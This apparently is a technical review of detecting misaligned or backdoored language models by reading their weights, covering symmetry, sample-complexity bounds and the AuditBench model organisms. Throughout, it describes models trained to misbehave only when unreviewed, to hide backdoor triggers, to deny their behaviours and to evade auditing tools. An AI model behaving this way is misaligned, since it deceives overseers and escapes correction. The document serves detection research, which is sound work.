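# Training detectors of misaligned models from few labelled examples by pretraining on network weights

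## Detectors that read a model's weights

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed and can be read by anyone who has the file containing them. A weight-reading detector is a classifier that takes these weights as input and predicts how the network will behave. A disposition detector predicts a disposition, which is a stable tendency to behave a certain way under certain conditions, such as a language model's tendency to defer to users who are wrong.

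Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a supplier's language model has a particular hidden behaviour. The auditor has 30 models known to have it, because colleagues trained it into them, and can download several thousand others that nobody has labelled for it. Thirty examples are very few for machine learning, and each is a list of several billion numbers. A classifier trained on the raw lists would therefore find many accidental patterns that distinguish the 30 from the other models.

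Researchers have proposed two remedies. The auditor can first train part of the detector on the thousands of unlabelled models, and can also create more labelled examples by rearranging the weights of the 30 labelled models in ways that don't change their behaviour. Experiments are needed to tell whether this reduces the number of labelled models required from thousands to tens.

### From a file of weights to a verdict

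Weight space learning is the field that treats trained networks as data. An architecture's weight space is the set of all parameter values it allows, and each trained model is one point in that space. A dataset of trained models is called a model zoo. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pipeline as two functions. A weight encoder $\phi$ maps the weights $\theta$ to a short vector, the embedding $z = \phi(\theta)$, and a second function $g$ maps the embedding to the answer, $y = g(z)$.

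In the simplest version, $g$ is a linear probe, which multiplies each entry of the embedding by a coefficient and compares the sum with a threshold. If the embedding has 64 entries, the probe has 65 values to fit, and a few tens of labelled models can at least constrain those, given some penalty on large coefficients. This leaves the difficult part of the task to the encoder. *Hyper-Representations* (Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth, 2021) used linear probes in this way to test what the embeddings of small networks contained. Hyper-representation is the paper's term for an embedding that an encoder learns from a zoo without labels.

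The encoder need not be a learned one. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, built a small detector from hand-chosen summaries. The objects were 38 LoRA adapters, which are fine-tuning updates that developers store as the product of two thin matrices and add to a frozen base model. Paul summarised the update at each layer by its size, its shape and its direction, and fitted a logistic regression to the summaries. On 11 held-out adapters the classifier separated healthy from harmful training objectives with an AUC of 1.00. (AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive above a random negative; 0.5 is chance.)

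Paul then trained a classifier to tell healthy adapters from adapters trained on reversed preferences with DPO, a method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. The classifier gave every adapter made by a different procedure a lower drift score than every DPO adapter. A perfect score on eleven adapters that share a training history with the training set is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on a model whose training history is unknown.

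### Why read the weights at all

Running a model may not reveal a hidden behaviour, because the behaviour may need a trigger that the auditor doesn't guess. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt (the standing instructions above a conversation) indicated that nobody would review the answers. One left clear dangers out of its answers, and another stopped before finishing the task. They also trained five controls without the behaviours. They ran ten standard attacks on all ten models, took 100 completions for each attack and model, and had a language model judge them. The misbehaviour appeared at indistinguishable rates in the altered models and the controls.

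A detector that reads a model's activations, the intermediate values the model computes while running, still depends on which prompts the model is given. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) demonstrates this on a language model with a backdoor, a secret trigger string that makes the model comply with harmful requests. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, separated the activations of prompts with the trigger from those of prompts without it when 313 of the prompts contained the trigger, but failed when only ten did. An auditor who does not know the trigger has no prompts that contain it.

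A model's weights do not depend on which prompts an auditor tries. If training gave the model a behaviour, the weights contain some trace of it, even if the behaviour never appears in a test. Experiments are needed to show whether a small classifier can find that trace among billions of other numbers. Some experiments on backdoors are encouraging. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation of benign and poisoned adapters on held-out benchmarks for three model families, without running any model, but leaves attackers who adapt to the detector for future work.

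Some alternatives to weight-reading also don't need the trigger. Kane and colleagues fine-tune a small share of the suspect model's parameters on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour and measure how readily the model learns it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a public reference model to reproduce the suspect's activations on harmless text, then look for prompts on which the two models still differ. Both methods need a training run for every suspect, whereas a trained weight-reading detector needs only one pass over the weight file. This difference matters when screening a public repository, but much less when examining a single important model.

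### What one label costs

The 30 labelled models in the auditor's collection are model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known disposition so that researchers can test detection methods on them. The term comes from biology. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, an August 2023 research agenda from a team at the AI company Anthropic, describes them as "in vitro demonstrations" of failures. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger compares the work to mouse studies, in which researchers create an example of a disease in the laboratory to study it.

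A disposition label is a statement about one whole model, such as "defers to users who are wrong: yes". In earlier work on weight spaces, Schürholt and colleagues remark that labels are relatively simple to obtain, which is true for the properties they studied. For example, running a digit classifier on a test set gives its accuracy. No such test can establish that a downloaded language model is "not secretly deceptive", and if one could, the detector would be unnecessary. The label therefore has to come from how the model was made.

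Creating a model with a known implanted behaviour takes a training run. *AuditBench* is a public collection of such language models. For each one, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter on 6,000 conversations or 40,000 synthetic documents, then trained a second adapter to stop the model from confessing. They scored the model's responses in 50 scenarios to check whether it had learned the behaviour.

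Paul's experiment shows what can happen when the last step is skipped. Paul made ten of the adapters by writing a direction associated with eroded refusals, or with flattery, directly into their matrices rather than by ordinary training. These models produced repetitive text at every strength tested, and the automatic safety judge marked it as unsafe. Anyone who relied on the intended label or the judge's score alone would have labelled ten broken models as harmful. The auditor also needs to train controls, which are models that went through similar training without acquiring the behaviour. Without them, the detector may learn to recognise fine-tuning in general.

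Unlabelled models are easy to download in large numbers. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,669,509 public model repositories on the sharing platform Hugging Face on 28 February 2026. Zhong and Raghunathan found more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of a single language model, Llama-2 7B, in July 2025. However, most public models have no documentation, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025). They also vary in architecture and quality. *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025) describes a search that returned 22,055 computer-vision models, from which the researchers kept 2,000 for training after checking that each one loaded properly. An unlabelled model may also have the behaviour the auditor is looking for, so it can't be assumed to be a negative example.

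### Two neurons that change places

Both remedies rely on the fact that neural networks with very different weights can compute exactly the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) defines a symmetry as a transformation of the weights that leaves the function unchanged. The best-known example is reordering the hidden neurons.

An example network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds its bias and applies the ReLU activation function, which replaces a negative result with zero. The output multiplies the two hidden values by the outgoing weights and adds its own bias of 1.

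| Hidden neuron | Weights on the inputs | Bias | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | −1 | 4 |
| B | 3, −1 | 1 | −1 |

For the inputs 2 and 1, neuron A gives 1·2 + 2·1 − 1 = 3 and neuron B gives 3·2 − 1·1 + 1 = 6. The output is 4·3 − 1·6 + 1 = 7.

If we store B first and A second, the hidden values are 6 and 3, the outgoing weights are −1 and 4, and the output is still −1·6 + 4·3 + 1 = 7. The outgoing weights have to move with their neurons. If they had stayed in the old order, the output would have been 4·6 − 1·3 + 1 = 22.

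A program that reads the file as a plain list gets quite different inputs from the two versions. Row by row, the first is (1, 2, 3, −1, −1, 1, 4, −1, 1) and the second is (3, −1, 1, 2, 1, −1, −1, 4, 1). Eight of the nine entries differ, and the distance between the two lists is about 9.2, which is greater than the length of either list as a vector (about 5.9).

The general rule uses a permutation matrix $P$, a matrix of zeros and ones that reorders the entries of a vector. For layer $l$ with weights $W_l$ and biases $b_l$, the reordered network has

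$$W_l \to P W_l, \qquad b_l \to P b_l, \qquad W_{l+1} \to W_{l+1} P^{\top}.$$

The activation function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, so reordering before it or after it comes to the same thing, and $P^{\top}P$ is the identity matrix. With $a$ for the values that enter the layer,

$$W_{l+1}P^{\top}\sigma(PW_l a + Pb_l) = W_{l+1}P^{\top}P\,\sigma(W_l a + b_l) = W_{l+1}\,\sigma(W_l a + b_l).$$

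The $N_l$ neurons in a hidden layer can be ordered in $N_l!$ ways, independently of the other layers, so a network has $\prod_l N_l!$ equivalent versions, where the product runs over the hidden layers. This number is 2 for the toy network and about 13 trillion for a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons each.

Reordering neurons is one of several ways to change a network's weights without changing its output. Another, in a ReLU network, is to double a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights. The attention layers of language models have further symmetries.

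### Stretching thirty labels

The first way to reduce the number of labels needed is self-supervised pretraining, which trains the encoder on a task built from the unlabelled models themselves. One such task is reconstruction, in which the encoder compresses a model's weights into the embedding and a second network learns to restore the weights from it. Another is contrastive learning, in which the researcher makes two altered versions of each model, and training pulls their embeddings together while pushing the embeddings of different models apart. The auditor then freezes the encoder, embeds the 30 organisms and their controls, and fits only the probe. The probe can detect a behaviour only if the embedding retains information about it. An encoder trained to restore weights is likely to record whatever varies most across the zoo, and a behaviour that appears under one rare condition may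 account for very little of that variation.

Augmentation, the second saving, adds altered copies of the labelled models to the training set. Permuted copies suit this well because they keep their disposition labels without another behavioural check. Han and colleagues define invariance as the transformed weights giving the same output as the original ones for every input $x$, which includes triggers that nobody has discovered. Schürholt and colleagues note that permutation yields valid new samples with almost no computation. They also added random noise and erased random stretches of the weights. These changes alter the function a little, so when a disposition is narrowly triggered, the copy can only be assumed to keep its label. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) shows theoretically that augmentation amounts to averaging over the symmetries and makes learning more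 sample-efficient. But permuted copies teach the detector only that order is irrelevant. Thirty organisms in a thousand orderings each make 30,000 training examples, but these still come from 30 training runs and carry whatever quirks those runs had in common.

### Augmentation, invariant architectures and canonical forms

Augmentation is one of several ways to stop the order of neurons from misleading a detector. It changes the training data and leaves the encoder as it is. In the toy case, the encoder is trained on both nine-number lists with the same label and gradually learns to treat them approximately alike, but this is not guaranteed to hold for orderings absent from the training data.

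An invariant architecture gives both lists the same embedding even before training. A simple one for the toy network would gather the four numbers that belong to each neuron, (1, 2, −1, 4) for A and (3, −1, 1, −1) for B, apply the same small function to each group and add the results, since a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Deeper networks are harder to handle because the outgoing weights of one layer are the incoming weights of the next. A common solution is to turn the network into a graph with neurons as nodes and weights as edges. Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) point out in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* that an encoder without such a design has to use capacity and data to learn which weight settings are equivalent. This seems a strong argument for an invariant design when there are only 30 labelled examples, though pretraining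 weakens it somewhat because the encoder can learn the equivalences from unlabelled models.

*On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) lists an intermediate route alongside these two, running an ordinary encoder on every transformed copy and averaging the outputs. With 13 trillion copies, one would have to use a sample.

The auditor can deal with the problem by converting every model to a canonical form before the encoder receives it. The canonical form is one standard representative chosen for each set of equivalent weights. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) contrasts this approach with augmentation, which spreads supervision over many versions of an example. For the toy network, it is enough to sort the neurons of each layer by bias, a rule that appears in *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space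 Networks* (2026). A has bias −1 and B has bias 1, so both files end up with A first.

Sorting is unreliable when two biases are nearly equal. As *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) notes, a small change can then switch their order, and two models that differ by a few training steps may get quite different canonical lists. A more reliable method is to align every model to a fixed reference network. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) describes one version, which permutes the hidden neurons to maximize the inner product of the model's weights with the reference's. Finding the best alignment is a hard combinatorial problem, and practical algorithms return approximate answers. In *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025), the alignment step removes the permutation symmetry only approximately, so it is followed by a graph network that respects permutations.

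## What sets the number of labelled models needed

An auditor can train most of a detector without labels, but the final probe needs labelled models. The number needed depends mainly on the length of the embedding and whether it still encodes the disposition. It also depends on how closely the labelled models are related, since thirty near-copies provide much less information than thirty different models.

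### More features than models

Suppose the auditor has 30 labelled models, organisms and controls together, and an embedding with 64 entries. The probe then has 65 adjustable values but only 30 labels to fit. If the embeddings are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), the probe can fit any of the $2^{30}$ (about a billion) possible labellings perfectly, including one assigned by tossing a coin. A training accuracy of 100% is therefore no evidence that the probe can detect misaligned models.

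Shortening the embedding helps less than one might expect. For $n$ models in general position and a probe with $p$ adjustable values, the share of all labellings that the probe can fit perfectly is

$$2^{1-n}\sum_{k=0}^{p-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

With 30 models, the share is 100% for an embedding of 29 entries, exactly 50% for 14 entries and 0.4% for seven.

Fitting the training labels is easy, then, and the harder matter is how many labels the probe needs to do well on new models. Linear regression has an exact answer. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, analyse least squares with $d$ independent Gaussian features and a linear target plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Their calculation implies that, with $n > d+1$ examples, the expected squared error exceeds the unavoidable noise by

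$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-d-1}.$$

Keeping this excess to a quarter of the noise takes $5d+1$ labels, which is 41 for an embedding of eight entries, 321 for 64 entries and 3,841 for 768. In the formula, the error grows without limit as $n$ approaches $d+1$, so a small collection of 30 models is close to the worst case when the embedding has about 30 entries.

In practice the auditor would add a penalty on large coefficients, and then the number of entries matters less than how the embeddings are spread. Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, use a standard measure of this, the effective dimension

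$$\sum_m \frac{\lambda_m}{\lambda_m+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda_m$ is the variance along the $m$-th principal direction and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. A direction with large variance counts as nearly one and a direction with small variance as nearly zero. Take an invented embedding of 64 entries in which five directions have variance 10 and the other 59 have variance 0.01. With a penalty of 1 the effective dimension is about 5.1. By the rule above, five directions need about 26 labels, whereas 64 need 321.

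A good pretrained embedding could save labels in this way only if the disposition varies along directions that the unlabelled objective preserves, and varies enough to remain detectable under the penalty. If the disposition lies along one of the 59 weak directions, as a rarely triggered behaviour might, the penalty shrinks its coefficient to about 1% of the correct value and the probe misses it.

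### What the theory of contrastive learning assumes

There are theorems that say when an embedding learned without labels will separate classes. Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, assume that the data come from hidden classes, and that each pair which training pulls together consists of two independent draws from the same class. The labelled task afterwards is to tell some of these classes apart. Let $L_{un}(f)$ be the contrastive loss of an encoder $f$, and $\tau$ the probability that two randomly drawn classes are the same. With one negative example per pair, the average loss of a linear classifier on the learned embedding is then at most

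$$\frac{L_{un}(f)-\tau}{1-\tau}$$

for every encoder $f$ that training could have chosen, plus a term that shrinks as the number of unlabelled pairs grows.

The bound holds for a very simple classifier, which compares an embedding with the mean embedding of each class. A mean can be estimated from few labels. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, Arora and colleagues got 90.6% average accuracy on two-class tasks when they computed each mean from five labelled images, and 92.0% when they used all the labelled images. On the much harder task of telling all 100 classes apart, five labels per class gave 25.0% accuracy, and a linear classifier trained on all the labels gave 36.9%.

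Ten labels for a two-class task is about what the auditor hopes for. But the researchers in this experiment used the class labels to pair different images of the same class. The equivalent for weights would be pairs of different models with the same disposition, which the auditor can't collect without already having the labels. The auditor instead has pairs of altered copies of one model. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) makes a similar objection for images, that altered copies stay dependent within a labelled class, but suggests that independence is still plausible within much finer hidden classes, such as one type of car. For fine-tuned models, a finer class could easily be a training recipe rather than a disposition.

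The guarantee is also an average over tasks, weighted by how common the classes are in the unlabelled data, so a disposition found in one public model in a thousand would hardly affect that average. Arora and colleagues also construct a case in which training produces an encoder that maps every input to zero, because the examples within each class are too spread out, even though another encoder would separate the two classes perfectly. The same might happen with organisms that share a disposition but differ in almost everything else.

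*Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) drops the assumption of independent pairs. It defines a graph whose points are all possible altered examples, with an edge between two points if both could be alterations of the same original. Two very different photographs of French bulldogs may share no alteration, but a chain of intermediate photographs connects them. The theorem assumes that the graph has at most $m$ well-connected clusters and few edges between classes. If the embedding has more than $2m$ entries, the error of a linear probe is at most about $\alpha/c^2$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\alpha$ is the error with which the best classifier recovers the label from an altered example and $c$ measures how hard it is to split a cluster.

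If the only alterations to the weights are reorderings of neurons, this graph connects each model only to its own reorderings. The graph then has as many clusters as there are models that differ by more than a reordering, and the embedding would need more than twice that many entries. The theorem does not imply that two deceptive models will end up near each other.

Random noise does create edges between different models, but it may connect the wrong ones. An organism and its control usually start from the same base model and differ by a short fine-tuning run, while two organisms built on different bases can be far apart. Noise strong enough to connect the two organisms would probably connect each of them to its control first, and the theorem would then fail because $\alpha$ would be too large.

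HaoChen and colleagues state in their introduction that the number of labels only needs to grow linearly with the length $k$ of the embedding. Their theorem is weaker. For $r$ classes and $n$ labels, its main label term is $rC_k\sqrt{k/n}$, where $C_k$ is at least $2(k+1)$. With two classes, an embedding of length 64 and the unstated constant set to 1, bringing this term below 0.1 would take more than 400 million labels. No one needs that many in practice, so the bound is no guide to the actual number. It is still useful because the label term does not depend on how complex the encoder is. That complexity instead affects how much unlabelled data is needed.

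### How much symmetry saves

Results on symmetry are more exact. Elesedy and Zaidi compare any predictor $f$ with its average over all symmetric versions of the input. They prove that averaging lowers the expected squared error by the squared size of the part of $f$ that averages to zero. The proof assumes that every symmetric version of an input is equally likely. This is reasonable for networks trained from scratch, since random initialisation treats all the neurons in a layer alike.

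Their formulas also cover the auditor's situation, where there are fewer examples than features. As an illustration, suppose there are 30 examples with 100 features each, reordering the features doesn't change the target, and signal and noise both have variance 1. Ordinary least squares, taking the smallest solution that fits, has an expected excess error of 1.13, which is worse than the excess of 1 from always predicting zero. Averaging the fitted rule over all orderings of the features reduces the excess to 0.50. A rule that is invariant from the start has only one coefficient to fit, for the sum of the features, and its excess is 0.04. In this example, building the symmetry in before fitting gives a lower error than averaging afterwards.

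The saving is large because the invariant rule can express so little. In the toy network with neurons A and B, an invariant linear rule uses only the sums over the two neurons, (4, 1, 0, 3), and the output bias of 1. It has five coefficients instead of the nine in an ordinary linear rule, but it can't distinguish between networks that share the same five values. These exact formulas don't apply if an encoder processes each neuron nonlinearly before adding.

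Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, extend the theory to a broad family of nonlinear methods. Invariance to a finite group of symmetries $G$ lowers the error bound as much as multiplying the number of examples by $|G|$, the number of symmetries, and no method can achieve a better rate. A continuous family of symmetries also reduces the dimension of the problem. However, the proof requires a compact group, so it doesn't cover the rescaling of ReLU neurons, because the scaling factor can be any positive number.

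Taken at face value, a gain of $|G|$, the size of the symmetry group, would make 30 labelled networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons equivalent to about 400 trillion. But that gain is relative to a method without the symmetry built in, which would have to learn it from labelled examples. The full gain also requires many examples. Bietti and colleagues show that an invariant method behaves as if it had $n/\nu$ examples, where $\nu$ approaches $1/|G|$ only as $n$ grows, and in high dimensions it can do so very slowly. Thirty labels are far from that limit. Without assumptions about the data, there may be no provable gain at all. For two-layer networks, *Statistical Learning Guarantees for Group-Invariant Barron Functions* (2025) shows only that the invariant class is no more complex than the ordinary one.

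*When and How to Canonize* (Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues, 2026) compares canonical forms with other methods by covering number, the number of balls of a fixed radius needed to cover all possible inputs. In the paper's bounds, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to this number. Invariant methods have the smallest covering number, methods that ignore symmetry have the largest, and canonical forms always fall between them.

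Sorting neurons by bias does badly on this measure because it handles nearly equal biases poorly. For ten neurons with four numbers each, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a radius of 1/4, the bounds of Sverdlov and colleagues give at most 3.3 million balls for an invariant method and at least 2.1 billion for sorted lists. Unsorted lists need 1.1 trillion. These numbers are useful only for ranking the methods, since none is close to a realistic number of labels, and Sverdlov and colleagues caution that their error bounds may not be tight.

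An encoder that averages over orderings can be approximately symmetric without running on all 13 trillion of them. According to *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry* (2025), exact symmetry can require a number of transformed copies proportional to the size of the symmetry group, $|G|$, while approximate symmetry requires a number proportional to the logarithm of $|G|$. Here $|G|$ is 13 trillion, and its natural logarithm is about 30.

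### The ceiling on reordered copies

A reordered copy of a model organism contains no new evidence about whether the model is deceptive, because anyone with the original file can make the copy by drawing a random permutation that is unrelated to deception. If the encoder is invariant to reordering, the copy has the same embedding and label as the original. A thousand copies of each of the 30 models then repeat each row of the training data a thousand times, which leaves the average loss, and so the fitted probe, unchanged.

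The averaging result of Elesedy and Zaidi limits how much augmentation can help. If an auditor trains a detector on reordered copies, averaging that detector over all orderings gives an invariant detector whose squared error on new models is at least as low. This kind of augmentation therefore cannot beat the best invariant learner, though an invariant encoder that keeps only sums may well do worse than an ordinary encoder with good pretraining.

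The same limit appears in the error bounds. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* proves that augmentation lowers the complexity term in a standard bound but does not change a second term, $\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of original examples and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. For 30 models and $\delta = 0.05$, this second term is about 0.5 on a loss scale from 0 to 1, however many augmented copies the auditor adds. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 3,000 original models.

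Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, make a similar point by counting orbits, where an orbit is the set of all transformed versions of one example. If a flexible classifier can assign arbitrary labels to $n$ rotations of each of $k$ images, its ordinary complexity is $nk$, but the complexity that matters for learning under the symmetry is $k$. They also prove that training on augmented data is not optimal, even when some rule in the class fits all the transformed copies. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) compares error bounds and ranks averaging over transformations ahead of augmentation, and augmentation ahead of plain training.

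Shao and colleagues show that augmentation can even do harm when the real data contain only some of the transformed versions and no rule in the class fits both these and the rest. Photographs that are always upright are one example. Models fine-tuned from one base may be another, because short fine-tuning generally leaves the base's neurons in their places. If every organism, control and suspect has the same neuron order, shuffling the neurons of the training models trains the probe to handle a variation that never occurs in the models it is used on.

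### Models that share a recipe

Reordered copies are an extreme case of a common problem. The formulas so far count independent examples, and model organisms are seldom independent. Researchers often make several from the same base model, with the same training data or for the same behaviour. When $n$ models form groups of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two models in a group, the effective number of models is

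$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

The divisor, called the design effect, is the factor by which correlation inflates the variance of an average. AuditBench, for example, has 56 models in 14 groups of four, one group for each behaviour. If we assume a correlation of 0.8 within each group, they count as $56/3.4$, or about 16 independent models. The true correlation is unknown. A correlation of 0.5 would give about 22, and 1 would give 14.

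Training more models for the same behaviours would add almost nothing to the effective number. With 100 models for each of the 14 behaviours, or 1,400 models, the effective number at $\rho = 0.8$ is only 17.5. Adding 14 models, each with a new behaviour, could nearly double it. Reordered copies have $\rho = 1$ under an invariant encoder, so they add nothing.

The formula strictly applies to averages, such as a measured accuracy, and is only a guide to how much a classifier can learn. Its consequence for testing is firmer: the auditor should hold out whole groups, because a detector trained on three models of a group can succeed on the fourth by recognising their shared recipe. The auditor should define the groups by whatever the suspect model will not share with the training set. For a detector of one disposition, that is likely to be the base model or the training method.

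### Small test sets and rare dispositions

Testing the detector also requires labelled models. Suppose it classifies 18 of 20 independent test models correctly. The 95% Wilson confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 70% to 97%, so the detector could still be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Comparing two detectors takes even more test models. If pretraining raises true accuracy from 80% to 90%, an experiment needs about 200 independent test models per detector to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Running both detectors on the same models usually reduces this number. Testing a claim that 30 labelled models are enough for training may therefore take several times as many labelled models.

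The same difficulty applies to measuring the false-alarm rate. A detector that flags none of 60 independent benign models could still have a false-alarm rate of 4.9%, because a detector with that rate would flag none of them about one time in twenty. With 95% confidence, $n$ clean results rule out only rates above roughly $3/n$.

Whether 5% is acceptable depends on how common the disposition is. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 10,000 public models have it and that the detector catches 90% of them.

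| Assumed false-alarm rate | True detections | False alarms | Share of flagged models that have the disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 0.09% | 9 | 9 | 50% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, eleven of every twelve flagged models are benign. For half the flags to be correct, the rate has to fall to 0.09%. Confirming a rate that low would take about 3,300 benign models, even if the detector flagged none of them.

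Measuring a detector's false-alarm rate does not require a label for every model. If the disposition is rare, nearly all public models are benign, so the share that the detector flags is close to its false-alarm rate. An auditor can measure that share on thousands of downloaded models. Measuring the detection rate, however, requires models known to have the disposition, preferably from training recipes that the detector has never seen.

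## The supply of labelled misaligned models

Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench, a collection of models for comparing auditing tools, in February 2026 because earlier work had supplied only a handful of test models. The collection is also an obvious place to look for labelled models.

### AuditBench as a training set

All 56 AuditBench models start from Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and play a fictitious assistant named PRISM-4. Some of their 14 behaviours would worry an auditor, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of inventing citations on AI safety. Others are merely odd, such as getting much more peppy as a conversation goes on or defending the dignity of inanimate objects. A detector of misalignment in general would have to learn from a class that mixes the two kinds.

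Sheshadri and colleagues made four models per behaviour by combining two ways of implanting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. Half of the models learned from 3,000 conversations in which another language model demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. An automated questioner then drew out confessions, and a language model rewrote the answers to remove them. One version of each model was trained on the rewritten answers with supervised fine-tuning. The other was trained with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which also trains the model away from the original confessions.

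An auditor who wants to detect one disposition, such as deference to users who are wrong, has four positive examples in AuditBench and 52 models with other behaviours. There are also versions built on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model from Alibaba. The crossed design helps because every behaviour occurs under every recipe, so the recipe alone can't identify the behaviour. But AuditBench has no models that went through the same training without acquiring a hidden behaviour. To train a detector to distinguish models with a hidden behaviour from models without one, the auditor would need negatives from elsewhere, and those would lack both the PRISM-4 role and the training against confession.

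Existing auditing tools work much better on models trained with some recipes than with others. Sheshadri and colleagues gave 13 sets of tools to an investigator agent, a language model that questions the model being audited and then makes ten guesses at its behaviour. Averaged over the tools, at least one guess was right in 51.3% of audits when the model had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents and then had supervised fine-tuning against confession. The figure was 22.2% when the same 14 behaviours were trained with demonstrations followed by KTO. Tools that read or alter activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easier group, but lowered it by three or four points on models trained with KTO. None of these tools reads weights directly, so the figures don't carry over to a weight-reading detector, but they are a good reason to distrust any detector whose results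 come from a single recipe.

### When the label is wrong

An AuditBench label records the behaviour researchers tried to implant in a model. They checked that every Llama model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did, which is a fairly low standard. Kane and colleagues needed clean test cases for their own method, so they preregistered a stricter standard and screened 13 of the Qwen3-14B models on prompts that should trigger the behaviour. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour in more than 50% of its responses. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between its rate and the original Qwen3-14B's also had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points.

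Seven of the 13 models passed. Each of the six that failed was supposed to show a different behaviour: deferring to users, flattering them, promoting itself, favouring Russia, writing reward functions that an AI system could exploit, or hiding messages in synthetic data.

An AuditBench model can fail the test and still be correctly labelled, so a failure rate of nearly half doesn't mean that nearly half the labels are false. A flattering model can fail because plain Qwen3-14B flatters too, and a model that shows a behaviour 40% of the time does have it to some degree. The sample is also tiny (the 95% Wilson interval for the pass rate runs from 29% to 77%) and covers only the smaller base model. Still, suppose the auditor has 15 organisms and 15 controls. If the organisms fail at the same rate and those that fail really lack the disposition, about seven of the 15 positive labels would be wrong.

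Those seven models look like controls with respect to the disposition. Including them moves the organisms' average embedding towards that of the controls and shrinks the gap between the two averages to 7/13, or 54%, of its true size. The number of models needed to estimate a gap to a given relative precision grows with the inverse square of its size, here by a factor of $(13/7)^2 \approx 3.4$. Thirty models would therefore give only the precision expected from about nine if all of them had the disposition.

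All 15 organisms went through the training, so even the seven mislabelled ones, in which it didn't take, carry every trace of the recipe. This can reverse the ranking of two detectors. On a test set with the same label errors, a detector that recognises the disposition perfectly gets an AUC of only 0.77, because a random "positive" has the disposition with probability 0.54 and otherwise gets the same score as the negatives. A detector that recognises only the recipe gets an AUC of 1.00, so the auditor would choose it.

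The auditor can avoid this. They built the organisms and know their triggers, so a check like that of Kane and colleagues requires only some prompts and a judge. Screening would leave perhaps eight of the 15 organisms. The auditor could instead keep them all and train the detector to predict the measured rate of the behaviour, so that weak organisms get low target values.

### Thousands of labels for one kind of behaviour

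The largest labelled collections belong to a related kind of auditor, one that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own change. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, started from a base model $M$ and trained thousands of LoRA updates $\Delta_i$, each with a known description $y_i$. They then trained one further adapter $A$ across all of them to minimise

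$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{M\oplus\Delta_i\oplus A}(y_i\mid q),$$

where $q$ is a fixed question and $\oplus$ means adding an update to the weights. Only $A$ changes during this training. If it works, attaching $A$ to a fine-tuned model that nobody has labelled makes that model answer the question correctly. There is no separate weight encoder, since the language model itself turns its changed weights into words.

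In the main experiment, each update made the model refer to one topic, such as the Harlem Renaissance, whenever a message began with a secret code. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter $A$ on 4,660 topics and tested it on 100 others by asking "What topic were you trained on?" A language model scored the answers from 1 (almost unrelated to the true topic) to 5. Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it, and Gemma3-4B averaged 4.82 and 1.12. Scores rose steadily with the number of labelled updates. They stayed high, at 4.66 and 4.58 on Qwen3-4B, when the code was an invisible character that never appeared in training.

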